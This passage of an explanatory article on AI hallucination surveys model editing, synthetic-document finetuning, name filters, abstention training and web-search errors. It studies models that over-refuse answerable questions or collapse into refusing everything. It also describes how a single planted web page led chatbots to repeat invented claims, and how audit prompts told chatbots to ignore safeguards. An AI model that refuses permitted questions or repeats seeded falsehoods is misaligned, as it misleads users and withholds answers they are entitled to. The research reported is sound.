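The average in the realistic test was 38.5%. Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing, which means that the usual test supplies the correct earlier tokens whatever the model would have written. For example, one question asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. A model that would have started with the wrong first name can still get credit for "Coppola" after the test has supplied "Horacio". The usual test also stops as soon as the answer reaches the right length, which hides any errors that follow. Models edited with GRACE and WISE often gave the right answer and then continued with errors. In the example about the bears, the usual test would accept "None"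 and never show a following sentence about Marfusha.

Yang and colleagues also edited the same model many times in a row, as a developer handling a stream of complaints would. After 1,000 edits, the average success rate was only about 10%. Fine-tuning did best in the table. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) notes in its literature review that carefully configured fine-tuning competes better with model editing than earlier work suggested.

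Another difficulty with the bear correction is that it is a denial. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine recent editing methods on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. In one example, they changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. When they gave the edited model "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", it still continued with "English". They then did the reverse, making an edit with the statement that her language is not English. When they asked for her language, the model again produced "English". The edits seemed to link her name with the word, mostly regardless of whether the sentence contained "not". If the same happened with "Russia has not sent 49 bears into space", the edit would strengthen the false claim.

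An unfinished sentence that ends in "not" is an unusual test, since people rarely ask for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues therefore also asked the edited models whether the new fact was true or false. All the methods did much worse on this test than on those where the model had to produce the new answer.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with multiple-choice questions. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was edited with three different methods, the edited models gave the new answer 58.5% to 78.0% of the time when they wrote freely, but chose it much less often when it appeared next to the old one. In one example, the model wrote the new answer, "DC Universe", but chose the old one, "New Gods", in the multiple-choice version. Gu and colleagues conclude that such edits change what a model writes without replacing what it stored before. But showing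 the model its old answer may also make that answer more likely, so the test could exaggerate the problem. A user could also show the model its old answer, for example by asking "Was it 49 bears or none?"

In a reasoning model, an edit can change the final answer without changing the reasoning before it. *CRANE* (2026) reports that existing editing methods fail on reasoning models that process both images and text, and that the standard tests miss these failures because they don't examine the reasoning.

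### Training on documents that state the fact

A developer can also teach a model a fact the way pretraining does, by training it on many texts that mention the fact. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this with invented documents. The developer starts with a description of a world in which the chosen fact is true. A language model then writes many texts that could exist in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and reports, and the developer fine-tunes the target model on them. Each text mentions the fact in a different context, so the training presents it alongside its causes and consequences instead of as the answer to one question.

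In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested how firmly models hold inserted facts. They checked whether a model used the fact in related problems several steps away and kept to it when challenged. They also trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations, and checked whether these treated the new fact like one learned in pretraining. Directly editing the weights did badly on these tests. Training on synthetic documents often did well, but when a fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world, models tended to abandon it under questioning, and the classifiers could distinguish it from ordinary knowledge.

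These experiments mostly taught models false facts, since it is hard to measure the effect of teaching a model a fact it already states correctly. Correcting the bear claim should be easier in this respect, because "no bears" fits the rest of the model's training data on Soviet spaceflight. The documents could include a history of the program, a list of the animals that flew and an article about the chatbot's mistake. A complete list of species would also give the model a basis for answering the question about wolves, but a list that left out tortoises might teach it a new error.

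The documents would need careful wording, because every text that mentions "bears in space" to deny it still puts those words together. The results with Darrieux's language show that a model can learn such a link and miss the denial. That experiment edited the weights directly, so a model trained on full documents may learn denials better. Generating and checking the documents also takes much more work than writing one corrected answer, and few developers would do it for a harmless story about bears.

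### Blocking a name

A filter checks the model's text before the user sees it, without changing the model's weights. In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names that did the same, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could write it again within days.

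At least two of the other names belong to men who had complained about ChatGPT's false claims. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT said he was guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Turley, an American law professor, wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. OpenAI did not publicly explain why it filtered each name. A filter would stop ChatGPT from repeating these stories, but also from saying anything true about the two men or anyone else with the same name.

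A narrow filter for the claim about bears in space could block "49 bears" but miss "52 bears". A broader filter could block every reply that contains both "bear" and "space", but it would also block "No bear has been to space" and perhaps an answer about the constellation Ursa Major, the Great Bear. Neither filter would block a false answer to the question about wolves.

### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

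The difference between blocking a claim and removing it from a model has become a legal issue in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations that process personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. People can also demand that organizations correct false information about them.

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking everything else ChatGPT might say about the person. A database operator could replace the wrong date, but a language model may produce a new guess each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai. In that case, there is no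 single wrong date to replace.

The second complaint, which noyb filed with the Norwegian authority in March 2025, concerned a much more serious claim. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It got his home town and the number and sex of his children right. Like Marfusha's rocket and launch site, these true details made the rest more believable.

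By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer when asked about him. But noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to prevent such errors. A correct answer with web search doesn't show that the false information is gone, since the model may be using the pages it was given. As with the bears, a useful re-test would need many attempts with search turned off.

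Regulators have also considered whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that they do not, and that a person's rights therefore apply to what a chatbot writes but not to the model behind it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said it depends on the model. If Hamburg's view prevailed, filtering out a false claim might be enough to comply with the law, even though the model could still produce the claim without the filter.

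Nobody could use these rules to get the bear story corrected, because they protect only living people. Vladimir Yazdovsky, the real physician in ChatGPT's article about Marfusha, died in 1999.

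## How are models trained to invent less?

Correcting the claim about 49 bears may not stop a model from making up a number for wolves. Other training methods are meant to reduce invention more generally, by teaching a model to abstain from questions it can't answer correctly. These methods don't require a list of errors, but the developer does need a way to find out which questions the model can answer.

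### Sorting questions by what the model knows

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) trained a model to give an answer and then state whether it is sure. They first had the model answer every question in a training set once. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers to all the questions, adding "I am sure" where the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" where it had not. A product using the trained model can hide the answers it is unsure about.

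Asking a question once is a crude test, because a model guessing among four choices is right a quarter of the time. In a second version, the researchers asked each question ten times, measured how much the answers varied, and put the half of the questions with the most varied answers in the uncertain group. This usually worked better, and sorting the questions required no answer key. However, as with semantic entropy, a false answer that never varied would count as certain.

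The sorting rule also affects how often the model abstains. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each question and called the question unknown only if all were wrong. A model with a 1% chance of being right on each attempt will get at least one of 256 right about 92% of the time, so this rule would usually count the question as known. With a single attempt, the same question would nearly always fall into the uncertain group.

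R-Tuning made three LLaMA-type models with 3 to 13 billion weights better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, as measured by average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers. On a set of exam questions, the largest model scored 68.9% with R-Tuning and 51.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. On exam subjects left out of the training, it scored 77.4% and 67.4%. But on another set of factual questions, also on subjects left out of training, the middle-sized model scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1%).

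### What a model learns from unfamiliar examples

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why such training works. If a fine-tuning example contains a fact the model didn't learn in pretraining, the model can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. When a user later asks about something unfamiliar, the model defaults to that kind of answer.

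They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. The fine-tuned model still tended to choose the right letter on familiar questions, but the less familiar a new question was, the closer its choices came to that same split.

They also fine-tuned three models on trivia questions, using 12 sampled answers per question to measure how familiar it was. The first model was trained on the true answer to every question, and it invented answers more often as new questions became less familiar. The second was trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and it increasingly gave that reply instead. The third was trained on "I don't know" as often as the second, but not specifically for unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply about as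 often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

The third model shows that examples of abstention have to use questions that the model being trained can't answer. A developer therefore can't simply reuse the same examples for a larger model that can answer more of those questions.

### A separate reward for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This doesn't require an example reply to every question. As on most benchmarks, "I don't know" usually scores the same as a wrong answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that this kind of training could reduce a model's refusal rate by more than 80%, which made it more likely to answer math problems that have no solution.

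TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It compares each answer with the others to the same question, using

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers the question about Adam Kalai's birthday twice, once with a wrong date and once with "I don't know". If both replies get a reward of −1, both have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. With TruthRL's rewards, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong date gets an advantage of −1 and "I don't know" gets +1.

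The reward for abstaining determines when a guess is worthwhile. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. If abstaining earns a, guessing pays only when p is greater than (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with four values of a, using a set of factual questions called CRAG. In this test, the model received retrieved documents along with each question:

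| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −1 to −0.5 cut wrong answers by 12.6 percentage points and right answers by only 2.6. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. Wei and colleagues consider 0 the best value because it gives the largest difference between right and wrong answers, but this result is almost built in, since a reward of 0 trains the model to increase that difference. A hospital might prefer 0.5 because it gives fewer wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the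 size of this reward controls the trade-off, and that larger models lose fewer right answers at moderate values.

Without the documents, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Averaged over CRAG and three sets of questions it hadn't been trained on, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen2.5 7B lost more right answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

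The reward for refusing can also depend on the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, estimates how likely the model is to answer each question correctly and sets the basic reward for refusing at 1 minus that estimate. Refusing therefore earns 0.2 when the estimate is 0.8, and 0.9 when it is 0.1. A further penalty keeps the model from refusing too often overall.

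### Confident replies and human ratings

Human ratings can work against this training. A rater who doesn't know an obscure poet's birthday may well prefer a reply with a precise date to one that says the date is unknown. To compare with TruthRL, Wei and colleagues also trained both models with the standard method based on human preferences. Without documents, Llama's wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 57.8%, and Qwen's rose slightly. With documents, wrong answers fell for both models. So the comparison doesn't show that human ratings always increase invention, and it didn't measure whether raters were responding to a confident tone.

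Developers can also use preferences to teach a model to abstain. *KARL* (2026) describes earlier methods that train a model on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply declines to answer and the other invents something.

### Shorter and vaguer answers

A model-written biography usually contains both true and false statements, so one grade of right, wrong or abstained can't describe it. Kang and colleagues instead gave each biography or film summary 2 points for every correct fact and subtracted 3 for every incorrect one. Leaving out a detail therefore raises the expected score if the detail has less than a 60% chance of being correct.

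Checking every fact throughout the training was too slow, so Kang and colleagues trained another model to predict the scores. That model can also make mistakes about unfamiliar subjects. If it gives a high score to an invented detail, the training will encourage more inventions. To prevent this, they trained the scoring model on text from the same base model, Llama 2 7B. On unfamiliar subjects, most of this text was wrong and had low scores, so the scoring model learned to give low scores to unfamiliar claims.

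The share of correct facts rose from 47% with ordinary fine-tuning to 64% in biographies, and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. When the scoring model was trained on text from GPT-3.5 instead, the shares were only 53% and 54%.

One of the subjects was *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show by Jim Henson. The ordinary model wrote about a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model with the new training wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is close, but it was a television show. For the film *The Whales of August*, the new summary left out a wrong name for Bette Davis's character, but it also left out the fact that Lillian Gish played Sarah. On average, though, the new answers contained at least as many true facts as the old ones.

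### Letting the user choose the threshold

A person looking for quiz ideas may accept more errors than a doctor would. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used this rule to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on math problems, with a different threshold each time. The training failed, as the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was and refused too many questions even when the threshold was zero.

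*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the division by the standard deviation in the advantage formula. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, twice correctly and six times incorrectly. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a 50% threshold and 9 points at a 90% threshold. But after the division, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58 at both thresholds. The size of the penalty matters only if the eight answers also include an abstention, and groups with all three outcomes were rare.

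They left out the division, but then very large penalties could dominate the training. At a threshold of 99%, one wrong answer loses 99 points. So they gradually introduced a factor of 1 − t on all the rewards. At the end of training, a right answer at a threshold of 90% earns 0.1 points and a wrong one loses 0.9. The model should still answer only if its chance of being right is above 90%.

This time, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the 4-billion-weight model's abstentions from about 19% to 49% across eight tests. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points short of the 90% requested.

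Obscure facts remained a problem. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, a larger version with 30 billion weights was right only 8.3% of the time when it had to answer. When it could abstain, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the requested level by an average of 37 percentage points, nearly the same shortfall as if its accuracy had been about 9% at every requested level. The new training did improve its overall score, apparently because it abstained more, but its abstentions hardly separated the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

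### When a model refuses everything

Penalties for wrong answers can also make a model stop answering altogether. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider a model that answers nearly every question and loses points on average. For example, if it gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 9 for a wrong one, and is right 60% of the time, it loses an average of 3 points per question. Training then makes it less likely to answer in general, including on questions where it would gain points. Once it almost never answers, it rarely gets the rewards that could teach it to answer again.

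Developers often add a term to the training objective to keep a model close to its earlier behavior. Che and colleagues show mathematically that this term also loses its effect as the model's probability of answering approaches zero. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative number to zero, so the training seems to be working.

The proof covers only simplified models. But in an experiment, ten training steps were enough for a language model with 1.5 billion weights to stop answering questions it could still solve. TruthRL's models did not collapse this way, so the collapse is a risk but not inevitable. Che and colleagues recommend having the model always answer and state its confidence. The product can then hide any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

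### Rewards for stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a method of this kind called RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, which was originally a way to grade weather forecasts. If a model guesses the number of bears and has a 30% chance of being right, its reward depends on its stated confidence as follows:

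| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the true chance of being right, the average reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers more likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which would earn a perfect score under the Brier score alone.

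Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. To test calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The average gap was 37 percentage points after ordinary reinforcement learning and 3 after RLCR. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively.

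On six other sets of questions, the average gap was 40 points before either kind of training, 46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 21 after RLCR. The ordinary method therefore made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it but still left a large gap. The model also sometimes gave several incompatible answers to one question in different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

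A model trained this way still writes fabrications, but it should give them low confidence scores. Unless the product shows those scores or uses them to hide answers, a user would still read false claims, such as that Russia sent 49 bears into space.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained to abstain, and found that they abstained too much. The models received retrieved documents with 1,000 questions, some of which they should have declined. Trust-Align 3B, which has 3 billion weights, correctly declined 89.3% of those, up from 35.7% before its abstention training, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

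The reported percentages imply that about 700 of the questions were answerable and 300 were not. The training therefore added about 160 correct refusals. It also led the model to decline 395 answerable questions. Its earlier version answered 43.2% of those correctly, which would be about 170 right answers. The test differed from the task the model was trained on, so these figures may exaggerate the loss of right answers. Still, *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes both excessive refusal and continued invention as known results of abstention fine-tuning, and *KARL* reports that models trained with methods such as TruthRL still refuse too much.

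### Does abstention carry over to other questions?

Wei and colleagues trained their models on factual questions, then tested them on grade-school math. Llama's wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and it abstained on only 2.7% of the problems. A model trained with their version of R-Tuning, which replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, compared with 83.0% for the original model. It had apparently learned to decline unfamiliar kinds of questions, whether or not it could answer them.

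Training on math can also improve how models handle factual questions. Wu and colleagues trained a small model to state its confidence in its answers to math problems. On factual questions, its confidence then matched its accuracy about as well as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, even though it knew far fewer of the answers. Shi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their model less likely to decline to answer, and that making 10% of the training problems unanswerable reversed much of this effect. This also improved the model's behavior on factual questions.

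*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) reports less encouraging results from training models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights on questions about when things happened. Fine-tuning on examples helped somewhat on other subjects, but reinforcement learning made the models overconfident, and the study concludes that abstention is difficult to transfer. These studies differed in both training and measures, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

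All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Researchers at Meta helped develop TruthRL, and researchers at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, worked on both attempts to let users choose a threshold. That does not mean either company trains its own chatbots this way.

Zhang and colleagues also tested R-Tuning on questions with false premises. On FalseQA, a set of questions that contradict common sense, their 7-billion-weight model refused 96.6%, compared with 18.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. It refused 99.2% of questions about invented concepts. However, they report no refusal rates for similar questions with true premises, and a model that refused everything would score 100% on both sets. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), which combines 20 sets of questions that models should not answer directly, questions with false assumptions were among the types that remained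 difficult even for the best models.

If a model answers "I don't know" to "How many wolves have Russians sent into space?", it leaves the false premise uncorrected. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to add a clarification after they refuse, which could explain what is wrong with the question. TruthRL rewards a right answer more than an abstention, so it could also teach a model to answer "none". That would work only if some training questions have false premises and the scoring program accepts a correction as the right answer.

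## Does web search remove false claims or bring them back?

Web search can supply a fact that a model lacks, or a falsehood that it would never have produced on its own. A model trained to abstain can say that it doesn't know how many wolves Russians have sent into space, and with web search it could look for the answer instead. But Copilot had web search when it repeated the story of the 49 bears, and some of the pages it cited were about ChatGPT's mistake.

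### How a chatbot answers from the web

In a typical product, the model decides whether a question needs a search. If it does, the model writes a query, such as "wolves in space Soviet program", in a format that the surrounding software recognizes. The software sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input text. The model then writes another query or starts its answer, often with links to the pages it used. On *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, all models use the same search engine. Gemini 3 Pro had the best search score and searched less often than other top models.

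If a search returns a page listing the animals that the Soviet Union launched into space, the model should be more likely to begin its answer about wolves with "None". But a page about twelve Russian space wolves would likewise make "Twelve" a more likely first word.

Errors can enter at every step of a web search. A model may not search if it already has a confident wrong answer. A query such as "names of Russian space wolves" repeats the false premise, and the search engine looks for matching pages, which may be wrong or about something else. The model can also add details that none of the pages contain. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, and found that about one in nine factual claims had no support in the cited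 sources. Only a small fraction of those unsupported claims were fabricated.

When chatbots with web search answer news questions wrongly, it is mostly because they didn't find a page with the right facts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Stanford researchers gave six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting in six languages. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong. The researchers used language models to sort these errors by cause, so the shares are approximate. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot hadn't found a relevant enough page. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same topic that contained different facts.

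Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a question about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi article put it at 7%. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always answered correctly.

The chatbots did much worse when researchers added a false detail to the question, such as a statement attributed to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. With the false details, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%, about the same as random guessing among five options. Noticing the false detail did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but chose the right answer only 55% of the time. Grok 4 flagged only 59%, but its searches often found the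 correct facts anyway.

### The same model with and without search

*Look It Up* (2025) compares four models' answers to the same questions with web search on and off. The comparison covers questions with stable answers, and only those on which the model chose to search when it could. For three of the models, these are the results on questions they had answered correctly without search:

| Model | Still right with search | Wrong with search | Share that became wrong |
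|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 215 | 22 | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 218 | 26 | 11% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 202 | 28 | 12% |

*Look It Up* describes such errors as relatively rare and concludes that search is generally safe to use. Losing about one right answer in ten still matters, although some of those answers might also have changed if the researchers had asked twice without search. Search helped all four models overall, but many of the answers that were wrong without it stayed wrong.

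In other comparisons, the effect of search ranged from large gains to losses. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), search raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3.5 model on French trivia questions from 47% to 79%. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of similar size, improved only from 51% to 63%, perhaps because it wrote worse queries. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o with search corrected 53% of the fact-checks it had got wrong without it. The test left out the fact-checks GPT-4o had first got right, so it could not detect new errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) also found that search made models consistently better at detecting and correcting false statements, and generally helped more than having the model reason before answering.

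*WildSEEK* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models on a mixture of factual and analytical queries and found that search did not meaningfully improve factuality. In a small experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), four models estimated statistics about subjects such as health and personality, with up to five searches per question. With search, the typical error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in this test, but that improvement could have been due to chance.

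The kind of question probably explains part of the difference. The answer to a trivia question is often on a single page, and the model only has to find it. A statistic may not be on any page in the form the question requires, and the model can end up using a related figure instead of its own better estimate. The question about wolves falls between these two, because a page may list the animals that flew without mentioning the ones that didn't.

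### You can't lick a badger twice

In April 2025, people discovered that they could type an invented saying into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an AI Overview that explained it. The historian Greg Jenner tried "You can't lick a badger twice". According to the overview, it meant that you can't trick the same person twice. Someone else entered "never throw a poodle at a pig" and got an overview describing it as a proverb with a biblical origin.

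The explanation of the badger saying isn't bad as an interpretation. Like the article on the benefits of M&Ms, it could pass for a sensible response to a silly request. But the overview also falsely presented the saying as one that people use, and the biblical origin of the poodle was made up.

These explanations didn't come from any web page. A year earlier, AI Overviews had told people to put glue on pizza and eat a small rock every day, advice that came from jokes on the web. With the sayings, search found nothing useful and the model wrote an explanation anyway. Google responded that, for nonsensical or false-premise searches, its systems try to find the most relevant results in the limited content available. An overview could have included a note that no record of the saying was found, but a search engine rarely finds a page stating that a phrase doesn't exist.

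### The hot dog champion

A single web page can be enough to turn this kind of gap into a false answer. In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his own website. The article ranked him first, based on an imaginary championship in South Dakota. It also listed real reporters, who had given permission, and people he had made up.

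Within 24 hours, Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026). Anthropic's Claude reportedly did not. A question about the best hot dog eaters among technology journalists closely matches the title of Germain's page, and he did not publish an error rate. The experiment shows that one page can be enough to make a chatbot repeat a claim, but not how often this would happen.

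Germain repeated the trick with an article on the traffic cops who were best at hula-hooping. The host of a Scientific American podcast interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, searched for them on Google while Germain was talking. The AI Overview named two officers he had invented, Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, who supposedly directed traffic with three hoops spinning.

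Another attempt, by Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, failed. She published an article claiming that a later contest in Paris had made her the champion, but when she checked, the answer still named Germain. He could not remember whether she had asked Google or ChatGPT. He thinks his claim was stronger because the BBC and several blogs had written about it by then. The BBC article said that the championship was a hoax, so a debunking may have helped keep the original false claim in the answer.

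Germain also found companies doing this for money. Some AI answers drew on pages where a company had ranked its own product first, and one about a medical product relied on a fake study.

### Why absurd claims are easy to plant

Researchers call a topic with few good pages a data void. An absurd claim falls into one because nobody publishes a denial before someone makes the claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's record of search interest in hot dog-eating technology journalists was a flat line. Before Germain's article, newspapers had no reason to report that technology journalists hold no hot dog-eating championship.

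Germain's page was the only one about the event, so a search found nothing to contradict it. If someone published a page saying that Buzz Aldrin was the first person to walk on the Moon, a search would also return many pages naming Neil Armstrong. A model could still have rejected Germain's page because it was a joke, because no other site mentioned the event, or because the author was also the winner, but without such a check, the only page on a topic will seem to be the best one.

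There was a similar void around Smith's question about bears. Articles making fun of ChatGPT's answer later filled that void with both the claim and its refutation, and Copilot repeated the claim.

### Two audits of false news stories

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false news stories. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, which it says led chatbots to use unreliable pages to answer questions they would once have declined.

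In the same figures, the share of false claims that the chatbots refuted rose from 51% in 2024 to 65% in 2025. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release that its broader failure rate, which counts refusals as well as false answers, therefore fell from 49% to 35%. Excluding refusals, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, which is smaller than the headline increase. The chatbots still became worse for someone who would rather get no answer than a false one.

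Search may not have caused the change. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had given chatbots access to the web and also made them decline less often. NewsGuard did not test the same chatbots with search turned off. It also chooses new false claims for each audit, and the results vary widely. The rate of false answers was 20% in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), published weeks before the anniversary report. It was 28% in June 2025 and more than 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). A different choice of month would have made the yearly increase look much smaller.

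Individual scores are even less certain, because each chatbot answered only 30 questions. The Decoder lists rates for August 2025 from 10% (three answers) for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot.

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots, all with web access, on false stories. On average, the chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, for example, every chatbot corrected the premise. Russia had shelled it, and pro-Kremlin outlets had blamed Ukraine.

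The two tests asked different questions, so the rise from 65% to about 75% is not a measure of progress:

| | August 2025 audit | July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 6 |
| False stories | 10, on politics, health, international affairs and companies | 15, spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them |
| Questions per chatbot | 30 | 30 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading, or meant to produce misinformation | Neutral or leading |
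| Age of the stories | Spreading that month | Up to about seven months old |
| Refuted | 65% | About 75% |

In 2025, a third of the prompts imitated a "malign actor" trying to get false text out of the chatbot, sometimes by telling it to ignore its safeguards. The 2026 test had no such prompts. Some of its stories were also older, so fact-checkers had more time to publish pages that a search could find. In NewsGuard's July 2025 audit, chatbots already refuted 75% of false claims, even with the malign prompts.

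NPR also tested search engines and the summaries above their results. For this comparison, it counted only complete failures. A chatbot or summary failed if it did nothing to challenge the false story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed least often and summaries most often. Google's AI Overviews refuted most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to refute most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

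Google objected to the method, saying that many of the failed responses included useful context and links. One response from Meta AI shows why this is hard to judge. It stated that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France after medical treatment, but the magazine had never published such a story. The sixth paragraph of the response added that Meta AI had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a refutation, and a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have seen only a false story attributed to a respectable source.

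After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. As with the names that ChatGPT could not write, this prevents known errors but doesn't reveal how the system would answer similar questions.

### Deliberate seeding or data voids?

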